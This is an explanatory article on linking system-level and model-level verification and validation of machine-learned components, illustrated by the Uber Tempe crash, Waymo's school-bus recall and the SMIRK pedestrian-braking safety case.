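# Joining system-level and model-level verification and validation of AI-enabled systems

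## The two views and why their evidence does not join by itself

An AI-enabled system is an engineered product, such as a car, an aircraft or a surveillance drone, with at least one function that depends on a model that learned its behaviour from examples. If the product could hurt people, its makers must show a regulator, a customer or their own safety board that it is acceptable for a stated use. Systems engineers and machine-learning engineers supply the evidence. Systems engineers take the system-level view, which describes the product by its functions, hazards, operating conditions and requirements. Machine-learning engineers take the model-level view, which describes the trained model by its data, architecture and measured performance. The two views meet at the machine-learned component, which consists of one or more trained models and the pre- and post-processing they need.

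Both professions call their checking verification and validation, or V&V. In systems engineering, verification means checking that something meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements, and the finished system, serve the actual need in actual use. A car that stops within the specified distance passes verification, but it fails validation if that distance is too long for real streets. In machine learning, however, the "validation set" is the portion of the data that developers use to tune a model's settings before anyone scores the result on a separate test set. A systems engineer who reads that a model "performed well in validation" can easily take this for a much stronger claim than the writer intended.

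### The V-model

Systems engineers commonly organise this work with the V-model, which draws development as a letter V. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (Wu, 2024) describes the left leg as decomposition and the right leg as integration. On the left, engineers start from the customer's needs, write requirements for the whole system, break them into requirements for subsystems and then components, and finish the detailed design. On the right, they build the components, combine them into subsystems and then the system, and test at every level. Each level of testing corresponds to a stage on the left leg. Unit tests check the detailed design, integration tests check the architecture, and acceptance tests check the requirements. *VReAct* (2026), a proposal for checking AI agents, borrows this pairing from the V-model. Engineers also check their work on the left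 leg by comparing requirements, design and user scenarios before they build anything.

Machine learning causes problems on both legs of the V-model. According to *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that machine learning breaks the V-model because its results are probabilistic and the V-model needs rigour. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* that the V-model is reaching its limits, but that an iterative extension built around data could take it further. Probability alone seems a weak reason to abandon the V-model, since engineers have long accepted failure rates for hardware. The left leg is the harder problem, because decomposition stops at the trained model. Nobody can write a detailed design of what each learned parameter should do,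 so the lowest-level tests have no matching design.

### From a requirement to a line of code

The V-model depends on traceability, meaning recorded links between each requirement and whatever implements or tests it that can be followed in both directions. Suppose a car must release its automatic brake whenever the driver presses the accelerator to the floor. A programmer implements this in a dozen lines, and a tester writes cases for a fully pressed pedal, a half-pressed pedal and a broken pedal sensor. The project's records link the requirement to the code, the test cases and their results, so an auditor can trace the requirement to its code, or any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. The aviation software guidance DO-178C calls for the same links, as Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*.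 The links show that the code fulfils each requirement and that all the code on the aircraft has a purpose.

Durand and his co-authors, two of them engineers at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, give several reasons why a trained model does not fit this pattern. A model may contain millions of parameters (the weights), and different subsets of them affect the output for different inputs, so nobody can trace the effect of a single weight. The layers between input and output also build up internal representations that people cannot read. An engineer derives the constants in a conventional yaw controller from physics and requirements, but training sets a model's weights from examples, so an auditor cannot trace a weight back to a requirement.

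The data remains traceable. If the weights come from examples, connecting them to a requirement means connecting the examples to it, and those examples contain part of the specification whether or not anyone intended it. A requirements document may contain the word "pedestrian", but whether the word covers a child on a scooter, or a person half hidden behind a van, depends on what the annotators (the people who label the images) marked. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), an interview study discussed below, an engineer said that annotators get confused over which lane a car occupies while it changes lanes. Each annotator who settles such a case makes a small requirements decision outside the requirements document. In principle, the remedy is a data requirement, which is a written statement of what a dataset must contain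 or what quality it must have.

How far back the trace should go is in dispute. Durand and colleagues recommend version control for all data, but they argue that certification requires tracing only the finished model and the test set, which an independent team keeps from the developers. They point out that the same training data could produce many different models, and that regulators already judge hardware by its performance without examining every cause. This position is coherent for a pass-or-fail decision, but it makes the whole argument depend on one test set and gives little help to an engineer who has to find out why a model failed and repair it.

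### A pedestrian missed at dusk

In a hypothetical example, a car with automatic emergency braking fails to brake for a woman crossing the road at dusk. The figures are invented, but the reasoning is standard.

The systems engineer begins with the hazard analysis, a study made early in development that lists the ways each function can fail, how severe the consequences are and how rare each failure must be. In an illustrative aviation analysis by Durand and colleagues, "runway not detected" is a major failure with a maximum permitted probability of one in 10,000 approaches. Such a limit is called a quantitative safety objective. For the car, the hazard is a collision caused by the brakes not acting. The engineer checks whether the event happened inside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as places, weather, light and speeds.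 It did, because the ODD includes dusk and speeds up to 50 km/h. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second. If the system takes half a second to react and then brakes firmly at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres to stop, 7 while reacting and 14 while braking. A detection must therefore arrive before the woman is 21 metres away, and none did. The engineer would say that the system violated a requirement inside its ODD.

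The machine-learning engineer sees a false negative. The detector, a neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian in a camera image, drew no box. The relevant measure is recall, the share of the objects present that a detector finds:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{objects found}}{\text{objects found} + \text{objects missed}}$$

On a test set with 10,000 pedestrians, the detector found 9,700, a recall of 97% and a miss rate (one minus recall) of 3%. Only 400 of the pedestrians appeared at dusk, and the detector found 320 of those, a recall of 80%. The engineer concludes that the training data contained too few dusk images, orders more, has them annotated and retrains the detector.

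Both accounts are correct, but they share almost no quantities. The 21 metres is not in the test set, and the 80% is not in the requirements. Even the 97% depends on a fact from the system-level view, which is how often pedestrians appear in each condition. Overall recall is a weighted average, $R = \sum_k w_k R_k$, where $R_k$ is the recall in condition $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of pedestrians who appear in that condition. The test set gave dusk a weight of 4%. In a northern city in winter the weight might be 15%, and the same detector would have an overall recall of about 95%. Durand and colleagues therefore define the ODD as a list of conditions together with their expected proportions. Few written ODDs for cars need the proportions for any other purpose, so a machine-learning engineer may have to ask for them.

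The two professions hand over different documents. Systems engineers produce hazard analyses, requirements, architectures and system tests. Machine-learning engineers produce datasets, annotations, metrics and model tests, and increasingly summaries called datasheets (for datasets) and model cards (for models). According to *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026), these summaries contain useful information but lack a structure that links a stated requirement to a metric and then to a test result. Putting both sets of documents in one folder does not link them.

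### The assurance argument

An assurance argument is a structured chain of claims, reasons and evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers also call it an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed GSN because safety cases written as continuous prose were unclear and hard to follow, according to *The Goal Structuring Notation*, York's own case study for the UK's national research assessment (REF). The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the notation. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the diagram shows, at increasing levels of detail, how arguments and evidence support a top-level goal.

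Five nodes are enough to show the idea for the braking car.

- Goal: the braking function is acceptably safe for pedestrians within its ODD.
- Context: the ODD, namely city streets, speeds up to 50 km/h, daylight and dusk.
- Strategy: argue separately over each way in which the function can fail to brake in time.
- Sub-goal: at dusk, the detector finds pedestrians 21 metres or farther away with a recall of at least 95%.
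- Evidence (GSN calls it a "solution"): test results on dusk images that the developers never saw.

A real argument would have many more sub-goals under the strategy, for instance for sensor faults and brake failures. With a measured recall of 80%, this fragment fails, and a reader can see exactly where. If the detector had scored 96%, the diagram would look complete, and the difficult questions would all concern the links between the nodes, such as why 95% recall makes the function acceptably safe and whether the test images resemble dusk in the cities where the car will drive. GSN gives an auditor a place to ask these questions, but following its rules does not ensure that the inferences hold.

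### Three links

The braking example needs three connections before the two bodies of evidence support one claim, and so does any joined argument.

1. System requirement to model requirement. Somebody has to derive, with reasons, what the model must achieve from what the system must do: from "stop before the pedestrian" to a recall at a distance, in stated light.
2. Model requirement to data. Somebody has to derive what the training and test data must contain, and show that they do contain it.
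3. Model result back to system behaviour. Somebody has to show that the measured score, on those data, produces the behaviour that the system requirement asked for.

Existing procedures cover parts of this chain. They include AMLAS, a published method for arguing that machine-learned components are safe, and draft standards from aviation bodies.

The link from model result back to system behaviour is the easiest to overlook, because a good score seems sufficient. The detector discussed earlier misses 20% of pedestrians at dusk, image by image. Suppose it can first see the woman at 35 metres and processes ten images a second. The car takes about one second to travel from 35 metres to 21, so the detector gets ten attempts. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they all come from one cause, such as a dark coat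 against a dark hedge, the chance is close to one in five. Recall is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a test on sequences of images or on the whole vehicle.

Recall also doesn't count false alarms. An engineer interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues wondered whether a recall of 100% would be good enough if precision, the share of detections that correspond to real objects, were only 50%. Such a detector would never miss a pedestrian, but it could make the car brake for shadows on a motorway.

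The difficulty also arises beyond cars, in digital twins, which are computer models that stay synchronised with a physical system and guide decisions about it. In *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) review work on digital twins and note that errors can spread between components after integration, yet developers typically build and evaluate the components in isolation. They also note that developers score predictive models on offline accuracy more often than on the decisions that follow.

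### What practitioners report

Two interview studies show how practitioners see the links. Between December 2021 and April 2022, Habibullah and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies that work on machine-learned perception for driving. They then discussed the findings in a workshop with about 20 participants. They recruited through open calls to the Swedish automotive industry and through their own contacts, and confidentiality prevents them from releasing the transcripts. Wu interviewed 11 developers, machine-learning scientists and technical leaders from nine software companies, all within two steps of his professional network, and derived eight propositions about using the V-model for software with learned components. His participants build mainstream software products, which are often validated with an A/B test, a comparison of two versions on live users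 that can't be used to validate a braking system.

On the link from system requirements to model requirements, 90% of the participants in the automotive study discussed how to break requirements down. One described the textbook method, which starts with a top-level goal, such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, and breaks it down through a functional architecture into smaller and smaller parts. Another rejected that method for automated driving because "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". Several practitioners described an approach in between, deriving requirements from scenarios and refining them through testing. Wu's interviews include a case of a missing system requirement. A team planned to run its model when a user saved a sentence, but liked the results and decided to run it after every new word. The model itself worked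 well, but the load on launch day was so high that several engineers had to drop their work to investigate. The engineer agreed that a reviewed design document containing the functional requirements could have prevented the incident.

The automotive engineers had more trouble linking model requirements to data. One said they could work out roughly what accuracy a function needs, but could not tell from that how precise the annotations must be. Developers have to make that second translation, and "it is easy for things to get lost". Another can measure the sharpness of an image objectively but cannot predict its effect on the model, because the relation is far from linear. An engineer recalled clients who arrived with clear precision targets for annotation that their own data made impossible to meet. Wu draws a similar lesson from his own interviews and proposes that teams treat data as a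 component with its own requirements, design and validation.

When teams cannot connect model results to system behaviour, they cannot tell which part of the system caused a fault. Seven of the 19 automotive participants, in four of the seven sessions, raised traceability. They said it is hard to find the module responsible when a function misses its target, because modules that work alone may fail in combination. The subject came up unprompted in some sessions, but the count does not measure how many companies have the problem. One participant called full traceability "something we aim for", which suggests that at least that company had not reached it. Wu heard the same complaint about support tickets that might stem from the learned part or from the rest of the system, and four of his 11 participants reported a gap between a model's offline scores and its results in the live product.

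Wu concludes that the V-model's clear boundaries and repeated checks suit these problems. This does not contradict Koopman, because Wu's evidence is about who is responsible for what, while Koopman's objection is about how strong a test result can be. Wu knows of no organisation that has adopted the V-model for machine learning, and he names its heavy documentation and poor fit with iterative work as likely reasons. Practitioners found his propositions sensible, but there is no record of their use.

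Newer interviews suggest that the links have become harder to maintain. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers, held between March and June 2025. The paper gives the number of companies as 13, but its list of interviewees names 11, because Volvo and Zenseact each appear twice. It describes written requirements that drift away from what retrained models do, re-testing that falls behind software updates, and unclear links between sensor requirements and model behaviour. A link that an auditor has checked may be wrong months later even though nobody edited the requirement. The interview quotations clearly show that technology and regional rules change quickly, but the specific kinds of accumulated "debt" rest more on Saeeda and Abraham's coding of the transcripts than on the quotations.

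*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, nine of them in automotive and safety-critical work, held between April and June 2026. Several work with end-to-end models, which turn camera images into driving actions without a separate detector. These models have no pedestrian recall to measure, so it is unclear where a model requirement would apply. Engineers trace a bad action back through model versions, training mix and labels, largely by experiment. Others described limits on the data. A product owner who analyses crashes across a vehicle fleet explained that severe impacts destroy the recording hardware, so a team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the worst tenth, which the product owner estimated accounts for 95% of fatal accidents. An annotation engineer uses the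 trained model to find bad labels by flagging sequences where its errors are unusually large. This method covers far more data than people could inspect, but it misses any mistake the model learned from the same labels.

These studies agree with the earlier automotive one, but together the three are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology or the University of Gothenburg led all three and recruited at least partly from the same regional industry. In Gopinath's study, a single researcher also did all the coding. The newest study adds an organisational explanation that the earlier ones only touch on. Participants told Gopinath and colleagues that teams own a data source, a model or a check, but no role owns the chain between them. A defect can then pass through several stages, each of which looks correct to the team in charge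 of it, before it shows up in the vehicle's behaviour.

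## Two failures on the road: Uber's 2018 crash and Waymo's school-bus recall

In March 2018 a self-driving test car from Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the autumn of 2025 driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and some did so again after Waymo had changed the software. The car in Tempe detected the woman more than five seconds before it hit her, and the taxis that Waymo describes in its recall had slowed or stopped for the bus before they moved off. Both cases would count as successes if measured by detection recall alone, because most of what went wrong happened in the steps between detection and driving.

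### The Tempe crash, second by second

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 Uber had equipped with its own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was going about 44 mph along a dry, lit road, on a route Uber had already mapped. The woman was crossing 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

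The software labeled every detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the goal associated with that label, such as driving along the lane, and from the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed its plan. The decisive rule was that whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history and started a new one.

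| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
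| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The woman was walking towards the car's lane, but the software's predictions alternated between a stationary object and one moving parallel to the car. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Even when a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the goal assigned to that label was to continue along the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, with the woman partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her to the right, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

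The software then registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second to let it check the hazard or the operator step in. This "action suppression" began without alerting the operator. If braking within those limits still could not prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, instead of braking hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

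By a rough calculation from these figures, the car passed the last point at which it could have stopped within Uber's braking limits a little over two seconds before impact. Under those limits the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their full permitted force, and a car at 45 mph needed about 42 metres to stop. The radar had detected the woman at 107 metres, but at 42 metres the software still classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. When it finally predicted a collision, about 22 metres remained. Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, because braking within the limits would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 40 mph. Removing the limits as well might have come close to preventing the crash. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, which would stop it in roughly 21 metres if the full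 force arrived at once, though real brakes take a moment to build up.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because it feared false alarms could make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The perception software's false-alarm rate had therefore shaped the braking design, and the delay also made the car brake late for real hazards. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph.

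### Separating the perception error from the missing requirement

The NTSB gives three reasons why the software never predicted the woman's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history each time it changed her label, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The wrong label is a perception error, which a machine-learning engineer would try to reduce with more data. The other two are design decisions about what the software should do with a label, whether or not the label is correct.

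Accounts of the crash can easily blur this distinction, partly because of NTSB's own wording. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a shorter technical document from the same investigation, attributes the missing pedestrian label to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, and adds that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report repeats this explanation in its factual chapter. In the more careful analysis chapter, NTSB writes that the software could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. It could predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed speed and direction, as long as it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

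More training images of people crossing midblock might have corrected the label, but a correctly labelled pedestrian would still have had no crossing goal. Adding a jaywalking goal for pedestrians would not have helped the woman either, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Of the three repairs, only keeping the tracking history when the label changes does not depend on the right label. Uber made that change and also added the jaywalking goal.

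Uber then replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. It reported that the new version would have labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres and started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran the test itself, and because the new version also contained other changes, the result cannot show which repair mattered. Volvo simulated its own factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber had switched this off during automated driving because the radars interfered with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the Volvo system avoided her, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, had similar results. The car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly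 before hitting it.

Uber had good reason to expect people to cross midblock. Its cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. But its prediction software did not account for jaywalking. The ODD restricted testing to mapped roads, speeds up to 45 mph and most weather, but did not cover what people do on the road. The fleet's accident record did not point to the problem either, since 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode involved another vehicle striking Uber's.

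Of the three links set out earlier, the link from system requirement to model requirement broke first. A requirement such as "predict that a person may cross anywhere" would have led engineers to ask what the perception and prediction software had to deliver. The design suggests that nobody wrote one, though Uber's internal requirements are not public. The NTSB found that Uber had no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risk of testing on public roads. The link from model result back to system behaviour also broke, since a change of label that might lower a classifier's score only slightly erased the car's whole record of the woman's movement. A test on sequences that counted how often labels changed for the same object would have measured this. Whether the link to data broke is unknown, because the investigation reports do not describe the training images,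 and an outsider cannot tell whether they included people pushing bicycles at night.

The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment, oversight of operators and handling of complacency contributed to it. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber's case for testing on public roads thus relied on a human to cover whatever the software missed. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

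### Waymo's software and the stopped school bus

In Waymo's case the requirement was already known. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), describes the incident, in which a driverless car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, turned left around it and drove past its extended stop arm.

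The Austin school district documented 19 violations. The Robot Report, a trade news site, quotes the district's letter to NHTSA, which describes one car passing a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle". The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient.

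Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA on 10 December. The cars had features that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. These features had caused no trouble of this kind until Waymo released new software on 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and moved off to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

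Both rules were reasonable by themselves. A car should not block a bus, and it should stay put while the bus is loading. The new prediction method brought the two into conflict, and the car followed the rule about blocking. The recall report does not state whether the prediction method is a trained model. If it is, the case shows how retraining can break a system requirement in a part of the software that nobody edited. The new version may even have predicted other road users better on average, since an average over all traffic would give stopped school buses very little weight. This is speculation, because Waymo has published no scores for it.

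The same objection applies to the figure Waymo's chief safety officer cited when he announced the recall. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* quotes him as claiming that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if the figure is right, it covers all of Waymo's driving, so the cars could still have a serious fault in one rare situation where the people at risk are children.

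### After the fix

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. In the new software, the need to avoid blocking another vehicle no longer takes priority over staying still for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended arm. Waymo also mentions "other enhancements" around school buses but doesn't describe them.

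Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the Austin district's complaint that five of its 19 incidents came after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring it about software updates. Some of those five cars may still have been waiting for the update. But a delayed update cannot explain the 1 December incident reported in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, because the rollout had finished two weeks earlier.

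According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car facing a school bus on a two-way road in Austin on 12 January 2026 was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, but the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

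The recall's explanation does not fit this incident, because the car did not move off to clear the bus's way. It queried a remote assistant about whether the law applied and received the wrong answer. NTSB has not published a reason for the query, but one plausible inference is that the software could not determine whether the signals were active. The remote assistant was then part of the safety function, and an assurance argument for that function would need evidence that the accuracy of the car's own detector could not provide: how often remote assistants answer correctly, how well they can see the bus on their screens, and whether the car should move based on a single answer.

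On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A recall query is not a finding of fault. According to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that draws on NHTSA's filing, reports that the regulator closed its earlier investigation in favour of the new one and that the total number of incidents is not public. A separate NTSB investigation was still open when the board released its preliminary findings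 in March 2026.

The update did not end the violations, but neither side's statistic shows whether it made them less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while the period after the update covers most of a school year, so most incidents could fall after the update even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply. Citations are also a poor measure because they depend on a camera or a witness and on a police decision. The earliest incident in Waymo's chronology, on 22 September, led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

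### Whether anyone traced the law to data and tests

The public record shows the legal requirement and the software change, but little of the work connecting them. Waymo reports that it deployed the fix after "successful validation", but its recall report does not describe the tests, how many bus encounters they included or what counted as a pass, and it does not mention training data. A company of Waymo's size probably has some of this information, and may have all of it, but outsiders cannot check.

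NHTSA's letter of December 2025 is almost a list of the missing records. The agency asked how the software detects and classifies stopped school buses, under what criteria the car or a remote assistant may decide to proceed, and how Waymo monitors whether its cars obey the signals on a bus. It requested every test related to the behaviour, with the metrics and criteria used, and every relevant design change since March 2020. It also asked how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus. Without the number of encounters, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the count of violations or compare the cars before and after the update.

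The original fault clearly involved a failure to connect model results back to system behaviour, since a change in prediction made the car drive illegally. A regression test, which repeats old checks on new software, could have caught this if it had placed the car in front of a stopped bus and required it to wait until the arm folded back. Waymo either had no such test, had one whose scenes did not provoke the conflict, or saw a warning and released the software anyway. The first two seem more likely, but the public documents do not show which happened.

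The incidents after the update also raise the question of whether Waymo defined the fault too narrowly. Its recall covers cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then set off too early. NHTSA's definition also includes passing a bus that is only preparing to load, and passing at any time while the stop arm is out. A fix could therefore pass every test written against Waymo's description and still leave cars breaking the law in other ways, as the January incident suggests. Verification would then have succeeded against a requirement that had become narrower than the need.

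Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps show how much risk the fault added, and the five other vehicles that passed the bus in January suggest that the human record is poor. But the law requires a driver to stop for a school bus even if other drivers fail to do so more often. An assurance argument would need to treat added risk and legal compliance as separate claims, with the number of stopped-bus encounters as evidence for both. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number, but neither the recall report nor the news coverage of the new inquiry gives it.

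## A complete safety argument for a pedestrian braking system

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. A group of Swedish companies and the research institute RISE built it in a two-year project and, unlike Waymo, published the records that connect its requirements to data and tests. The release includes the code, 185 GB of annotated images, the requirements, the test protocols and a finished safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe the work in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

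The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Borg and colleagues believe they are the first to apply the method completely without its creators on the team, although the creators gave the project a workshop. AMLAS covers only the machine-learned component and takes the system's safety requirements as given. It mainly suits models trained before deployment on a fixed set of labelled examples.

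### The six stages

Each stage of AMLAS produces documents and ends with the team building part of a GSN argument from a template. The full process yields 34 artefacts, lettered A to HH. Twelve are argument templates or completed arguments, and the other 22 include requirements, datasets, logs, test results and the model itself. Borg and colleagues call all 34 safety evidence, even the templates and arguments.

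| Stage | What the method asks for | Who did it for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which system safety requirements the learned component must meet | All partner organisations, in a hazard workshop |
| 2. ML safety requirements | Turn those requirements into measurable demands on the model, then validate them by expert review or simulation | The lead authors wrote them, and reviewers from the partners inspected them |
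| 3. Data management | Write data requirements, build three separate datasets and check them | The project team generated every image by script, and reviewers inspected the data specification |
| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models and select one using internal test data | Engineers from Semcon, with support from RISE |
| 5. Model verification | Test the model independently on data its developers have not seen | Engineers from Infotiv, who took no part in developing the model |
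| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system, plan for its likely errors and test the whole | The project team ran braking tests, and the first three authors, from RISE and Semcon, judged the two main requirements |

The stages form a loop, so if the model fails verification, the team may have to go back and collect new data or rewrite the requirement. For SMIRK, independence was strongest in stage 5. At the end of stage 6, the people who declared that the main requirements were met came from the two organisations that had developed the model.

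### From 50 metres to a 10% limit

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the step from system to model with a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian crossing. The stage 1 requirement is that, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. It deliberately avoids machine-learning terms because the same requirement would apply whatever technology was used.

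A detector outputs rectangles, called bounding boxes, on an image, so stage 2 has to define when a box is correctly positioned. In the example, the requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues then refine this requirement into performance requirements, such as detecting whether a person is present with at least 93% accuracy, and robustness requirements, such as working whatever the person's pose.

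The 10% limit is plausible. If the car judged distance by the height of the box, a box 10% too tall would make a person at 50 metres appear to be at about 45. But the example contains no such calculation. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the limit to "knowledge derived from the system architecture", which doesn't explain why it is 10% and not 5% or 20%. Under AMLAS, the team should justify this translation in the argument itself, so a finished safety case should include the missing reasoning.

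SMIRK uses the same sentence as York's example, but Borg and colleagues apply its 10% limit to the boxes in the annotated data rather than to the model's output. They judge the model's boxes by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. SMIRK accepts an IoU of 0.5 or more. A box 10% too large in both dimensions scores 0.83, and one about 40% too large in both still passes. A separate requirement limits the position error to 50 cm, which SMIRK met easily.

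### Four properties of a dataset

AMLAS requires the team to write data requirements for four properties. SMIRK has 20 such requirements, which include these:

- Relevance is how well the data match the conditions in which the system will work. Each SMIRK image must assume a camera position representative of the one on the car, which excludes aerial views, for example.
- Completeness is how fully the data cover the ways in which those conditions vary. SMIRK's images must show crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres.
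- Accuracy is how faithfully the samples and their labels represent the truth. Each box in SMIRK's labels must include the entire pedestrian.
- Balance is how the samples are distributed over classes and features. SMIRK's data must represent men and women in a way that ensures fairness between them.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the need for balanced data with a model that predicts acute kidney failure. Because 93.6% of its training data came from men, the high accuracy its developers reported is weak evidence of how well it works for women.

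Borg and colleagues adapted most of their data requirements from earlier research on pedestrian detection. In the completeness requirements, they replaced "sufficient" with "all" or "the complete range". An auditor can check "all distances from 10 to 100 metres" far more easily than "a sufficient range of distances", and can more easily see when a dataset falls short.

### Following one hazard down

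The partners' workshop found two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, though the driver can still brake. Or it might brake when nobody is there ("ghost braking"), which could also be fatal and which the driver can't counteract. A single system safety requirement addresses both hazards: SMIRK must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team followed ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough, to reach this requirement.

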